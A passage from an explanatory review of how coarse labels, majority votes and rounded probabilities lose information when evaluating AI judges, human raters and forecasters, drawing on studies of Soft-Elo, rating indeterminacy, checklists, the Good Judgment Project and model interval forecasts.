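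$$0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.65,$$

which is exactly the human figure. It is probably no coincidence that judges and humans picked the same winner in 72% to 78% of the comparisons where both picked one.

A disadvantage of the fixed value is that Kargi and Salinas found the best one, 75% for some judges and 85% for others, by looking at the human ratings they were trying to predict. They chose $\beta$ without using those ratings. But a developer with some human votes could estimate how often the judge's verdicts are right and record that number, without storing any gaps.

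Panels of judges show the same effect. Counting only the most common verdict among the eight judges on each comparison improved the order of the models, raising the rank correlation from 0.936 for a typical single judge to 0.958. But the average error grew from 48 to 56 points, because a majority vote removes even more of the variation in human votes. Averaging the judges' calibrated probabilities gave the best result on both measures, an error of 16 points and a correlation of 0.963, at eight times the cost of one judge.

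Soft labels can also make a leaderboard worse. On ComparIA, a French-language collection of votes, the score gaps of two Qwen judges barely predicted which response people preferred. Qwen3-32B changed its winner in 46.8% of comparisons when the order of the responses changed. The fitted $\beta$ dropped to about 0.13, which pulled all the ratings close together. That lowered Qwen3-32B's average error from 62 to 50 points, but the rank correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.58, so a developer who checked only the average error would have missed the worse ranking. Hard labels may have done better here because they treat a verdict that depends on the order as a tie, whereas Soft-Elo still uses the average gap.

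### Access, cost and calibration

Most of these read-outs need token probabilities, and a developer may get only some of them. OpenAI's service returned the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for a nine-point scale. On the 99-point scale without an explanation, the scores among those 20 tokens accounted for only 88% to 90% of GPT-4o's probability, so the computed mean was slightly off.

If a service returns no probabilities, the developer can ask the same question many times and average the answers, but this is expensive. GPT-4o's scores on the nine-point scale had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the average of ten samples is typically off by 0.25 points. To tell apart two responses whose true means differ by 0.2, a developer would need more than 100 samples of each. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) reports that judging the answers to three benchmarks once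 with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $500, so even ten samples per answer would have cost around $5,000.

A cheaper alternative is to ask the judge to write down a probability. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the judge writes a reason of up to 300 characters and then the probability that the answer is correct. This works with any model, but the number comes from a single line of reasoning, and Lail's dice experiment showed how unreliable stated confidence can be. Judges can also contradict their own scores. In 11.6% of the comparisons in which Kargi and Salinas's judges named a winner, they named the response that they had scored lower.

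Token probabilities describe which number the model is likely to write next, so they reflect its habits, such as a preference for multiples of five, as well as the quality of the response. The success of the mean shows that these probabilities help to rank responses, which they can do without being calibrated. But they only weakly predict how much people disagree. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's judgments and the spread of human judgments was between 0.19 and 0.27. On another dataset, it was 0.36 for the correctness of a response and about zero for its verbosity.

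Developers need some human votes to turn a judge's output into trustworthy probabilities. For Qwen3-32B, using the gap with $\beta = 1$ gave probabilities that were off by 14 percentage points on average, and fitting $\beta$ to human votes reduced this to 3. The fit needs little data, since Soft-Elo's average error was 19.2 points with votes on only five models and 17.8 with votes on 44. For the five judges tested that were not Qwen models, a $\beta$ fitted on LMArena 100K worked almost as well on two other collections as one fitted there. The error bars, however, needed human ratings from each collection. Intervals meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time did so only 71% of the time on a newer set of models and 82% on the French data, until Kargi and Salinas used such ratings to recalculate their widths.

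## Studies that ask human raters for one answer or several

Developers usually check an AI judge against labels from people, and many of the experiments above rated a read-out as better when it was closer to those labels. But human labels have often lost detail too. Most rating forms ask each person for one answer, and developers then reduce several people's answers to a majority vote. Matching such a label is therefore not a reliable test of whether an AI judge reads the text as the raters do.

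### One comment with two reasonable answers

Suppose a rater has to decide whether the comment "Nice driving, grandma" is toxic. The comment is teasing between friends but abuse under a video of an elderly stranger's accident. If the rater doesn't know the context and the instructions don't cover the case, "yes" and "no" are both reasonable. The rater can give both answers in a response set but has to pick one under forced choice.

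Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of the paper discussed earlier, model what happens to such a rater under forced choice. A yes/no question has three possible response sets: only "yes", only "no", and both. Let $\theta$ be the shares of raters who hold each one, and let $f$ be the chance that a rater who accepts both answers picks "yes" when forced to choose. The shares of forced choices, $O$, are then

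$$O = F\theta, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} O_{\text{yes}} \\ O_{\text{no}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & f \\ 0 & 1 & 1-f \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta_{\text{yes}} \\ \theta_{\text{no}} \\ \theta_{\text{both}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $F$ describes how raters choose one answer from those they accept. The full model has a second matrix for slips, such as lapses of attention.

Compare the joke about grandma with an insult, "Only an idiot would vote for this". Suppose raters who accept both answers pick each one half the time, so $f = 0.5$.

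| Comment | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Pick "toxic" when forced | Accept "toxic" at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Joke | 0% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 60% |

Raters' forced choices are the same for both comments, but a platform should treat the two differently. If it blocks any comment that at least half of its raters could reasonably call toxic, it should block the joke and publish the insult. If it blocks a comment only when at least a quarter of raters see no innocent reading, it should do the reverse.

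### Why more votes don't help

If a thousand people rated each comment, both would still get a soft label of about 0.3. For the insult, that number describes the raters well, since they fall into two camps of 30% and 70%. For the joke, the same number comes from people who could have given either answer. Averaging forced choices shows disagreement between raters, but it can't recover each rater's second acceptable answer, because the study never recorded it. A classifier trained on vote shares has the same limitation.

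When raters can give only one answer and 30% pick "toxic", the share who would accept "toxic" if they could give several answers could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Collecting more votes makes the 30% estimate more precise but doesn't narrow this range.

Asking the same people again would reveal a second answer only if they made a new choice each time. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how language models give way to user pressure, three annotators labeled 200 of the models' replies, 20 of which were repeats. Each annotator gave all 20 repeats the same labels as the first time. They may have found those replies clear, remembered them, or had a fixed habit for settling doubtful ones. The sample did contain doubtful replies, including two with the words "it is your call, go ahead", which a reader can reasonably take as permission or as a recommendation.

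Guerdan and colleagues express the missing information as a single number, $\beta$, the chance that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. With "toxic" as the positive option,

$$\text{share who accept "toxic"} = O_{\text{yes}} + \beta\, O_{\text{no}}.$$

For the insult, $\beta$ is zero. For the joke, 70 of every 100 raters picked "not toxic", and 30 of those 70 would also have accepted "toxic". So $\beta$ is $30/70$, or about 0.43, and the formula gives $0.30 + 0.43 \times 0.70 = 0.60$.

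### Choosing the wrong judge

Suppose a developer wants an AI judge to replace the people who rated the joke, and samples each candidate many times. Judge X accepts the same answers as the human raters, in the same proportions, but always picks "toxic" when both answers are reasonable. It picks "toxic" 60% of the time, and a conventional check counts it as wrong because most people picked "not toxic". Judge Y never accepts both answers. It picks "toxic" 30% of the time and "not toxic" the other 70%, which matches the human votes exactly. But on the platform that blocks anything at least half the raters could reasonably call toxic, X would block the joke, which is the correct decision given the human raters' response sets, and Y would publish it.

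Guerdan and colleagues used nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency. For each of several measures of agreement with people, they picked the best judge and tested it on the two jobs described at the start, blocking texts above a cut-off and counting how many texts exceed it. Judges chosen by agreement with forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The unit is probably percentage points, since an earlier version of the paper describes an extra error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 as 28%. The figure of 34% in the first draft came from one dataset and five models.

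The measures fall into a few families. The simplest is the hit rate, the share of items on which the judge's most frequent answer matches the raters' most frequent answer. Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also compare single labels but correct for agreement by chance. Others compare the judge's whole distribution of forced choices with the human one. The measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend is the squared difference between the shares that accept each option. On the joke, it is zero for judge X. Judge Y gets

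$$(0.6 - 0.3)^2 + (1.0 - 0.7)^2 = 0.18,$$

because 60% of the human raters accept "toxic" and all of them accept "not toxic".

In a version of the analysis with eight judges, selecting a judge by measures based on single labels worked poorly even when human raters rarely accepted a second answer. The best measure based on forced choices was the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human votes to the judge's, which is the extra log penalty (defined in the section on scoring rules) for using the judge's distribution to forecast the human votes. It did nearly as well as response sets until $\beta$ reached 0.2 or 0.3. The divergence in the other direction was less reliable. On the fluency of summaries, it ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the choice that added 0.28 to the error in the count. Some tasks showed no problem. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the judge with the highest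 Cohen's kappa was also the best at counting.

The human half of the experiment is partly simulated. The existing datasets contain only forced choices, so nobody knows which other answers the raters would have accepted. The researchers could ask the models for one answer and for several, ten times per item, and found that the models differed widely. For the fluency of summaries, $\beta$ ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. They then assumed that the human value lay within the models' range and tried different values. The 31% therefore shows what can go wrong if people settle doubtful cases in as many different ways as models do, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers also held $\beta$ fixed for all items in a task, although it probably varies a lot between items, as it does between the joke and the insult.

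### Better questions for raters

The simplest remedy is to add a third option, "maybe," and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Each response set then has its own answer, so a forced choice loses no information. The form has to define "maybe" because otherwise some raters will use it for comments they find mildly toxic and others for comments they don't understand.

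This approach is impractical on longer scales. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, so letting raters mark every rating they consider reasonable makes more sense. For existing data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking some raters both for a single answer and for every answer they consider reasonable. With 100 such pairs of answers, they could estimate $F$ well enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. Even so, if 70 of the 100 raters pick "no" and 30% of those would also accept "yes", the estimate of $\beta$ has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

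The guide to the accompanying software, also called *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, leaves open whether response sets take more of the raters' time. It suggests that they may save effort on yes/no questions, because raters no longer have to agonize over a choice, but may take more effort when there are many options. It also reports that hasty, error-prone response sets still produce the correct ranking of judges, because every judge is compared with the same flawed reference.

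Asking raters for more than a label doesn't guarantee more information. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), the human annotator who checked an AI judge's labels also recorded a confidence level for each one. The annotator marked "high" on 199 of 200 responses, so the confidence levels barely helped identify the doubtful ones.

### The case for short scales and checklists

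People can't always make the distinctions that a long rating scale requires. The developers of Salamandra, a family of language models, wrote a description of each score their AI judge could give. For some criteria, they couldn't describe five levels that even human experts could apply accurately, so they used yes/no questions instead (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025). If a rater's choice between a 3 and a 4 is arbitrary, merging the two scores removes noise.

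Checklists apply this idea on a large scale. A rater judging a medical answer responds to questions such as "Does it tell the patient to call an ambulance?" instead of rating the answer from 1 to 5. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that raters agreed significantly more often when Mallinar and colleagues split multi-part rating scales into specific yes/no criteria. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, uses 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians.

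A checklist can record fine detail even though each question is coarse. Ten yes/no answers can form 1,024 different patterns, whereas a five-point rating has only five possible values. Detail is lost if the developer stores only the total. SedarEval, one system described in the survey, keeps credits and deductions separate for this reason. An answer that earns five points and loses two has the same total as one that earns three and loses none, but the first needs its mistakes removed and the second needs more content.

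Specific questions also remove some of the ambiguity that causes problems when raters must choose a single label. A rater who doesn't know who is speaking could reasonably answer yes or no to "Is this comment toxic?", but "Does this comment mention the person's age?" has only one reasonable answer. The people who write the checklist still have to decide how the answers bear on toxicity, though, and they may disagree about that as much as the raters did.

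Studies that compare two-grade and three-grade scales mostly find higher agreement with two grades. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested AI judges on reports written by AI research agents, using a three-grade scale that allowed partial credit and a two-grade scale that didn't. The study measured agreement with human graders using macro F1, which averages how reliably the judge uses each grade. Across three judges and three agents, macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell reports apart by their grades.

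A large part of that gain comes from having fewer grades. If all grades are equally common, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two, a gain of 17 points. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the average still rises from about 0.32 to 0.46, but this is a smaller improvement than in the raw figures. Merging categories can never lower the share of identical answers, and a scale with only one grade would produce perfect agreement. Determining whether partial credit helps to tell reports apart would require a different test, such as whether the three-level scores predict which report a reader finds more useful.

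A two-level scale doesn't guarantee high agreement either. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) studied whether language models hold their position when a user argues against it. On 152 items, the AI judge and the human annotators disagreed mostly about partial surrender, and they agreed better when the question was only whether the model had held its position. But two people who answered that simpler question on 30 of the items had a kappa of only 0.395, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with people on the same items was between 0.405 and 0.469. The researchers infer that the borderline cases were ambiguous and that the judge wasn't at fault, which is plausible, though 30 items is a small sample.

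### How to read an agreement figure

Cohen's kappa compares the observed share of matching answers, $p_o$, with the share expected if both raters had answered at random with their usual frequencies, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

*BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, reports raw agreement and kappa for 200 yes/no judgments. Two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. These figures imply that the agreement expected by chance ($p_e$) was 69%, so most of the reviewers' agreement could have come from both giving the same answer about four times in five. The AI judge agreed with the two reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of the judgments, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.64. The judge seems close to the human standard in raw agreement, but the gap is more than twice as wide in kappa.

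The way developers combine the human answers also changes the result. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four annotators labeled 38 complete responses as correct, incorrect or erroneous. The AI judge's verdicts were the same in both comparisons, but its kappa was 0.70 against the majority label and 0.93 on the responses where all four annotators agreed. The second figure is higher because it leaves out every response the annotators disagreed on. Even the majority comparison leaves out three responses on which they split evenly. So 0.93 is good evidence that the judge handles clear cases, but it doesn't measure how the judge handles unclear ones.

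The annotators' average kappa with one another was only 0.63, and it is tempting to conclude that the judge, at 0.70, agrees with people at least as well as they agree among themselves. The comparison favors the judge, however, because a majority label contains fewer slips than any one person's answers. Suppose three raters and a judge each give the right answer to a yes/no question 85% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree on

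$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 75\%$$

of items. The majority is right 94% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on 81%. The judge appears to be better than the raters although it is exactly as good. A fair comparison would test each person against the majority of the others too.

A judge can also have high overall agreement while missing nearly everything the developer wants it to find. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) concerns benchmarks made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which is supposed to be grammatical and the other not. Some pairs are faulty because people don't share the intended judgment. When AI judges had to pick the better sentence, they nearly always picked the one the benchmark treats as grammatical. A panel of them flagged 1.7% of the pairs in BLiMP, an English benchmark, although human judges did not support the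 intended label on 5.5%. A checker that never flagged anything would be correct on 94.5% of those pairs.

On a French benchmark, the AI judges found 68% to 75% of the faulty pairs when they rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, compared with 38% to 46% with forced choice. But the ratings also produced more false alarms, on 5% to 23% of the pairs whose label at least three quarters of the human judges supported. Ratings are still preferable if a linguist reviews the flagged pairs, because false alarms then only take up the linguist's time, but not if the developer deletes those pairs automatically and loses good test items. Neither format came close to replacing a human panel, since the best AI judge did about as well as one person and worse than three.

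High agreement between two AI judges has a similar weakness, because it may only mean that both settled an ambiguity in the same way. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* used two judges on more than 100,000 replies, and they agreed closely. The human annotators also had trouble agreeing on the replies where the judges disagreed, so a split between judges can help to find ambiguous items.

### Longer scales and single numbers

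Shorter numeric scales do not always produce better agreement between human and model ratings. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, some with fairly objective answers and some about the quality of open-ended writing. The average human and model scores agreed best on the 0-to-5 scale, followed by the 0-to-100 scale and then the 0-to-10 scale. The best scale also differed between benchmarks.

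Raters in the study could use fractions on every scale, so a score of 3.7 out of 5 was as detailed as 74 out of 100. The study therefore doesn't show that five or six options are better than a hundred. The difference must come from how people and models use the numbers, for instance if models give a decent answer an 8 out of 10 and people give it a 6. Li and colleagues also cite older research on human ratings of computer-written text, in which continuous or fine-grained scales produced more consistent ratings than coarse ones.

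They measure reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. For the average of $k$ raters it is

$$\frac{V_{\text{items}}}{V_{\text{items}} + (V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{error}})/k},$$

where the $V$s are variances. The human and model panels were both highly reliable on every scale. But if half of the variation in one person's scores comes from the items, the reliability is 0.50 for a single rater and 0.92 for the average of 12. A reliable panel can thus contain people who disagree a good deal.

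Detailed answers can be inexpensive to collect when one number is enough. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024), in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, compared two ways of recording uncertainty about sentence pairs. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per pair on whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The other method asked two or three people per pair how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Jiang and colleagues argue that such a number costs no more to collect than a category, so the second method needs a small fraction of the labor.

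They converted the votes to the same scale by counting "follows" as 1, "neither" as 0.2 and "contradicts" as 0, then taking the average. These averages had a correlation of 0.70 with the direct ratings. Both methods ranked five classifiers, one of them a random baseline, in the same order of calibration. The two best classifiers had errors of 14.4 and 16.1 with the votes, but 23.1 and 23.6 with the direct ratings. Because that second gap is much narrower, direct ratings, the cheaper method, may be less able to separate models of similar quality.

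The conversion works because few sentence pairs get many votes for both "follows" and "contradicts". If 20% of people chose "follows" and 80% chose "contradicts", the average would be 0.2, the same as for a pair that everyone marked "neither". Readers often split into opposite camps on questions like toxicity, so an average could hide the disagreement. A single probability from each rater would still show the split if the developer keeps the individual answers and not only their average.

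## Tests on recorded forecasts: rounded probabilities, single numbers and ranges

Forecasts about elections or inflation can be scored against what later happened, without human raters. Researchers can therefore make archived forecasts coarser and measure how much worse they score. The largest test of this kind used forecasts by people. There is little evidence about rounding AI forecasters' probabilities, but more about their forecasts of quantities, because researchers have asked language models for ranges and full distributions.

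### Rounding 888,328 human forecasts

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored tournaments in which people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Participants in the Good Judgment Project entered a probability for each event and could change it until the question closed. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) rounds 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes/no questions, to match the vaguer terms that intelligence analysts use.

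An analyst who writes "we judge that" something will happen tells the reader only that it is more likely than not. To simulate this, Friedman and colleagues sorted the forecasts into two bins and replaced each one with the midpoint of its bin, 25% or 75%. They used three bins, with midpoints of 17%, 50% and 83%, to represent low, moderate and high confidence. They also tried seven equal bins and the seven categories that the US Director of National Intelligence recommended in 2015, which are narrow at both ends of the scale and around 50%. For each question, they calculated the percentage by which rounding worsened a group's Brier score, then averaged these percentages over the questions.

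| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Loss, seven official categories | Loss, seven equal bins | Loss, three bins | Loss, two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

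Superforecasters are the people the project ranked in its top 2% each year. Every loss in the table is statistically significant except the 1.9% loss for all forecasters with seven equal bins.

For calibrated forecasts spread evenly over the scale, the rounding formula from the theory section gives losses of 12.5% with two bins, 5.6% with three and 1.0% with seven. The actual losses for the whole group were about twice as large or more. One reason is that real forecasts cluster near the ends of the scale, where the midpoint of a wide bin is far from the actual forecast. About 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and rounding to two bins moves each of those by 25 points. The official categories lose less than seven equal bins because their lowest category stops at 5%, which keeps its midpoint close to forecasts near 0%.

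### Why the best forecasters lose the most

The 562% loss is an average of percentages, which a few easy questions can make very large. The superforecasters' average score can't have become more than six times as large, because that would make it about 0.62, and no forecast rounded to 25% or 75% can score worse than $0.75^2 = 0.5625$.

Suppose a superforecaster gives 7% to an event that doesn't happen and 30% to one that does. Rounding turns both forecasts into 25%. The first score rises from 0.005 to 0.0625, or about 1,180%, and the second from 0.49 to 0.5625, or 15%. The average of the two percentages is about 600%, but the average score rises by only 26%. The medians in the study are less sensitive to questions like the first. On the median question, superforecasters' scores worsened by 142% with two bins and 10% with seven equal ones.

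When rounding moves two forecasts by the same amount, the percentage loss is larger for the one with the better (lower) Brier score. If a calibrated forecaster's 40% becomes 50%, the expected score rises by 0.01, from 0.24 to 0.25, which is about 4%. If a 2% becomes 12%, the score also rises by 0.01, but from 0.02 to 0.03, which is about 50%. Superforecasters have low scores, so the same absolute increase is a larger percentage for them. Rounding may also raise their scores more in absolute terms, because forecasters who can identify near-certain events give more extreme probabilities, and rounding moves those further.

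A developer who wants to know how much rounding matters should therefore measure the change in the average score or, better, count the decisions that would change. The percentages do show that a vague scale hurts good forecasters most. Untrained people working alone lost only 0.5% with seven equal bins, so a developer who tested a scale on weak forecasters could wrongly conclude that it was precise enough for strong ones.

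### Where rounding helped

The lowest of the seven equal bins runs from 0% to 14%, with a midpoint of about 7%. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts in the lowest and highest bins, rounding improved the whole group's Brier score by 0.5% on the median question but worsened the mean by 3.4%. Under the log score, rounding improved the median by 7.5% and the mean by 1.1%.

Rounding can improve scores when forecasters are too sure of themselves. Suppose someone says 0% for a set of events and 5% of them happen. Rounding every 0% to 7% lowers the average Brier score slightly, from 0.050 to 0.048. The log score improves more. The researchers changed 0% to 1% before computing it, and rounding to 7% still lowers it from 0.24 to 0.20.

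The improvement comes from moving the forecasts away from 0%, which an analyst can do without giving different forecasts the same value. If 5% of the events that a person forecast at 0% have happened, the analyst can record that person's 0% forecasts as 5% and leave their 10% forecasts unchanged. Superforecasters were much less overconfident, and rounding their most extreme forecasts worsened their Brier scores by an average of 86%, compared with 1.8% for their forecasts near 50%.

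### What rounding old forecasts leaves out

Everyone in the tournament entered numbers, so the test can't show whether answering in words or in seven categories would have changed how people thought about the questions. It also assumes that a reader takes each category to mean its midpoint. Friedman and colleagues recount a case in which a reader did not. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Cuban exiles would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good, so the phrase misled him far more than rounding 30% to 25% would have.

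The tournament also included only questions that would have a clear answer within a short time. The average forecast came 76 days before the question closed, so the results may not extend to forecasts several years ahead.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, used survey experiments with national security professionals to test how people react to numerical probabilities. Professionals who received them were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This is some evidence against the common worry that precise figures make decision makers reckless, though caution isn't always the better choice. But when respondents had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. A study that rounds existing numbers can't detect this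 effect, because the overconfidence is already in the numbers before rounding.

### The dispute over false precision

Many analysts object to a forecast like 62% because it suggests more knowledge than the forecaster has. Mark Lowenthal, whose intelligence textbook Friedman and colleagues quote, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". One way to answer is to divide the probability scale into bins and find how many a forecaster needs before adding more stops making a measurable difference. Superforecasters needed an average of 11.3 bins. Individual questions, with everyone's forecasts pooled, needed an average of 6.1, and 42% of the questions needed more than seven.

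These thresholds depend on the amount of data as well as on skill. Small losses are easier to detect when a person has made more forecasts, so frequent forecasters tend to have higher thresholds. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the benefit of experience. They found higher thresholds among people randomly assigned to an hour of probability training or to a team. Education and numeracy made no clear difference.

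The essay *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* argues that when studies find no evidence of a loss, the reason is often too little data. Ordinary forecasters show no significant loss when an analyst rounds their forecasts to the nearest 10%, but the expected loss is small. For calibrated forecasts spread evenly around each multiple of ten, the rounding formula gives a loss of about 0.0008 in the Brier score, or about half a percent of the 0.153 that all forecasters averaged. With only 380 questions, a real loss of this size is hard to tell from luck.

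The essay's further claim that rounding can't reliably improve a forecast containing real information is too strong. The results at the ends of the scale show that it can when the forecaster is overconfident. The essay's practical proposal, which doesn't depend on this claim, is to keep the best estimate and state separately how far it might move, as in "12%, but with five more hours of work I'd expect to move by six points". A rounded "10%" is a less accurate estimate and doesn't show whether it came from a guess or from years of data. In the longer statement, the 12% describes the event and the six points describe the forecaster's ignorance, which keeps apart the two kinds of uncertainty that Lail tried to separate in AI judges.

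The objection is also weaker for a database than for a conversation. A developer can store 12.4%, show users "about 10%", and later check whether the extra digits helped. A developer who stores only the rounded figure cannot make that check.

### Round numbers in AI forecasts

People prefer round numbers. In the tournament data, 49% of forecasts were multiples of 10% and another 25% were other multiples of 5%. The 49% includes the 19% of forecasts that were exactly 0% or 100%, which may express certainty rather than a habit of rounding. According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), earlier research found that superforecasters often forecast in steps of 1%, but finer steps don't by themselves make a forecast more accurate.

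Language models may also favor round numbers, since GPT-4o gave extra probability to multiples of five when it rated responses from 1 to 99. But as of December 2026, no published study appears to have counted how often AI forecasts are round numbers, or to have rounded recorded AI forecasts and measured how much is lost.

The closest evidence comes from *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, in which Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to forecast 100 events and tested 37 additions or changes to a plain prompt. One of these, a warning against favoring round numbers, worsened the Brier score by 0.011, about 5% of the models' average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of prompts. A warning can change how a model approaches the whole question, so this result doesn't show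 how rounding would affect existing forecasts.

In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, which trained forecasters on event outcomes, the language model GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.186 before training and 0.165 after training with the Brier score as its reward. The rounding formula gives a rough estimate of how much rounding its forecasts to the nearest 10% would raise the score. If the forecasts are calibrated and evenly spread around each multiple of 10%, the increase would be 0.0008, again about half a percent. The gap between the best and worst scores of the five trained versions was ten times that increase.

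That estimate could be too low for rare events. Rounding to the nearest 10% turns a 3% forecast into 0%, and under the log score the penalty is infinite if the event happens. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so more of their forecasts would risk this penalty.

### Ranges from language models

When someone asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, it forecast about 4.76 million and added a "plausible range" from about 4.52 to 4.96 million. A developer who stores only the first number loses the range. But the range is hard to use, because it came without a probability of containing the actual population.

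*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives this example and tests whether models can provide ranges with a definite meaning. Its 1,000 questions, such as how large the silver supply shortfall would be in 2025, in millions of ounces, come from news stories. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 older news articles before giving a median and the two ends of a 90% interval.

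None of the 11 models produced intervals that contained the answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, then Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since may come closer to 90%.

A developer with enough past results could widen a model's intervals until they covered 90% of answers, as Kargi and Salinas did for their model ratings. Here, though, the developer would need to widen them by different factors depending on the size of the answer. For answers between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained the truth more than 80% of the time. For answers above 100,000, most models' intervals contained it less than 65% of the time. A single factor would leave the intervals for large answers too narrow or make those for small answers too wide.

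Qin and Andriushchenko also scored the intervals with the interval score described earlier, applied to logarithms so that questions in the millions wouldn't swamp the rest. The silver shortfall turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. A 90% interval from 100 to 150 scores

$$\ln\frac{150}{100} \approx 0.41.$$

An interval from 120 to 150 is narrower but just misses, so it scores

$$\ln\frac{150}{120} + 20\,\ln\frac{120}{117.6} \approx 0.22 + 0.40 = 0.63,$$

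which is worse.

The best models averaged about 7, far higher than the score of either interval in this example. The average is very sensitive to large misses. An interval that misses by a factor of 1,000, as might happen if a model confused thousands with millions, adds about 138 to that question's score. Fifty such misses in 1,000 questions would account for nearly all of an average of 7. Coverage counts every miss equally, so developers need both measures to distinguish a model that often misses slightly from one that occasionally misses by a factor of 1,000.

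If a model gives wider intervals when its estimates are worse, a user can judge from the widths which forecasts to trust, and a single number would lose that information. All the models showed this pattern, but some of it could come from the way the researchers scaled the results. They divided both the width and the error by the true value to put all questions on one scale. When a true value is much smaller than the model expected, both ratios become large, even if the model did not widen its interval for that question.

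### Full distributions and how to ask for them

A range gives two points on a distribution. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda and colleagues asked models for the whole distribution. They built 178 questions by filtering large datasets with randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. A model is unlikely to have seen such a figure but can estimate it from related knowledge. The model had to choose a type of curve, such as a bell curve, and state its center and spread.

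The researchers divided the curves' CRPS by the CRPS of a simple statistical method given five random records from the dataset. A ratio above 1 means the model did worse than this method.

| Model | Company funding | Health | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |

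By this measure, these models from 2024 and 2025 rarely beat five records. Their stated uncertainty was also an unreliable guide to their accuracy. On health questions, models tended to be more accurate when they gave narrower curves, but this was not consistently true for salaries or company funding.

The curves were still useful when combined with data. Suppose a model estimates an average salary at \$80,000, and data from a few job advertisements give an estimate of \$100,000 with a standard error of \$10,000. If the model's curve has a standard deviation of \$5,000, the usual statistical formula gives a combined estimate of \$84,000. If the standard deviation is \$20,000, the combined estimate is \$96,000. An analyst who has only the \$80,000 figure can't tell how much weight to give it.

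For salaries, o4-mini's estimate alone was closer to the truth than the estimate from five records only 37% of the time. But when Renda and colleagues combined the model's curve with the same five records, the result was better than the records alone 71% of the time. With 30 records, adding the curve helped 82% of the time for company funding but only 50% for health, where the records had already made it redundant.

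In this study, the researchers compared asking for the parameters of a curve with other ways of wording the request, such as asking for five percentiles, and found no meaningful difference for either GPT-4o or o4-mini.

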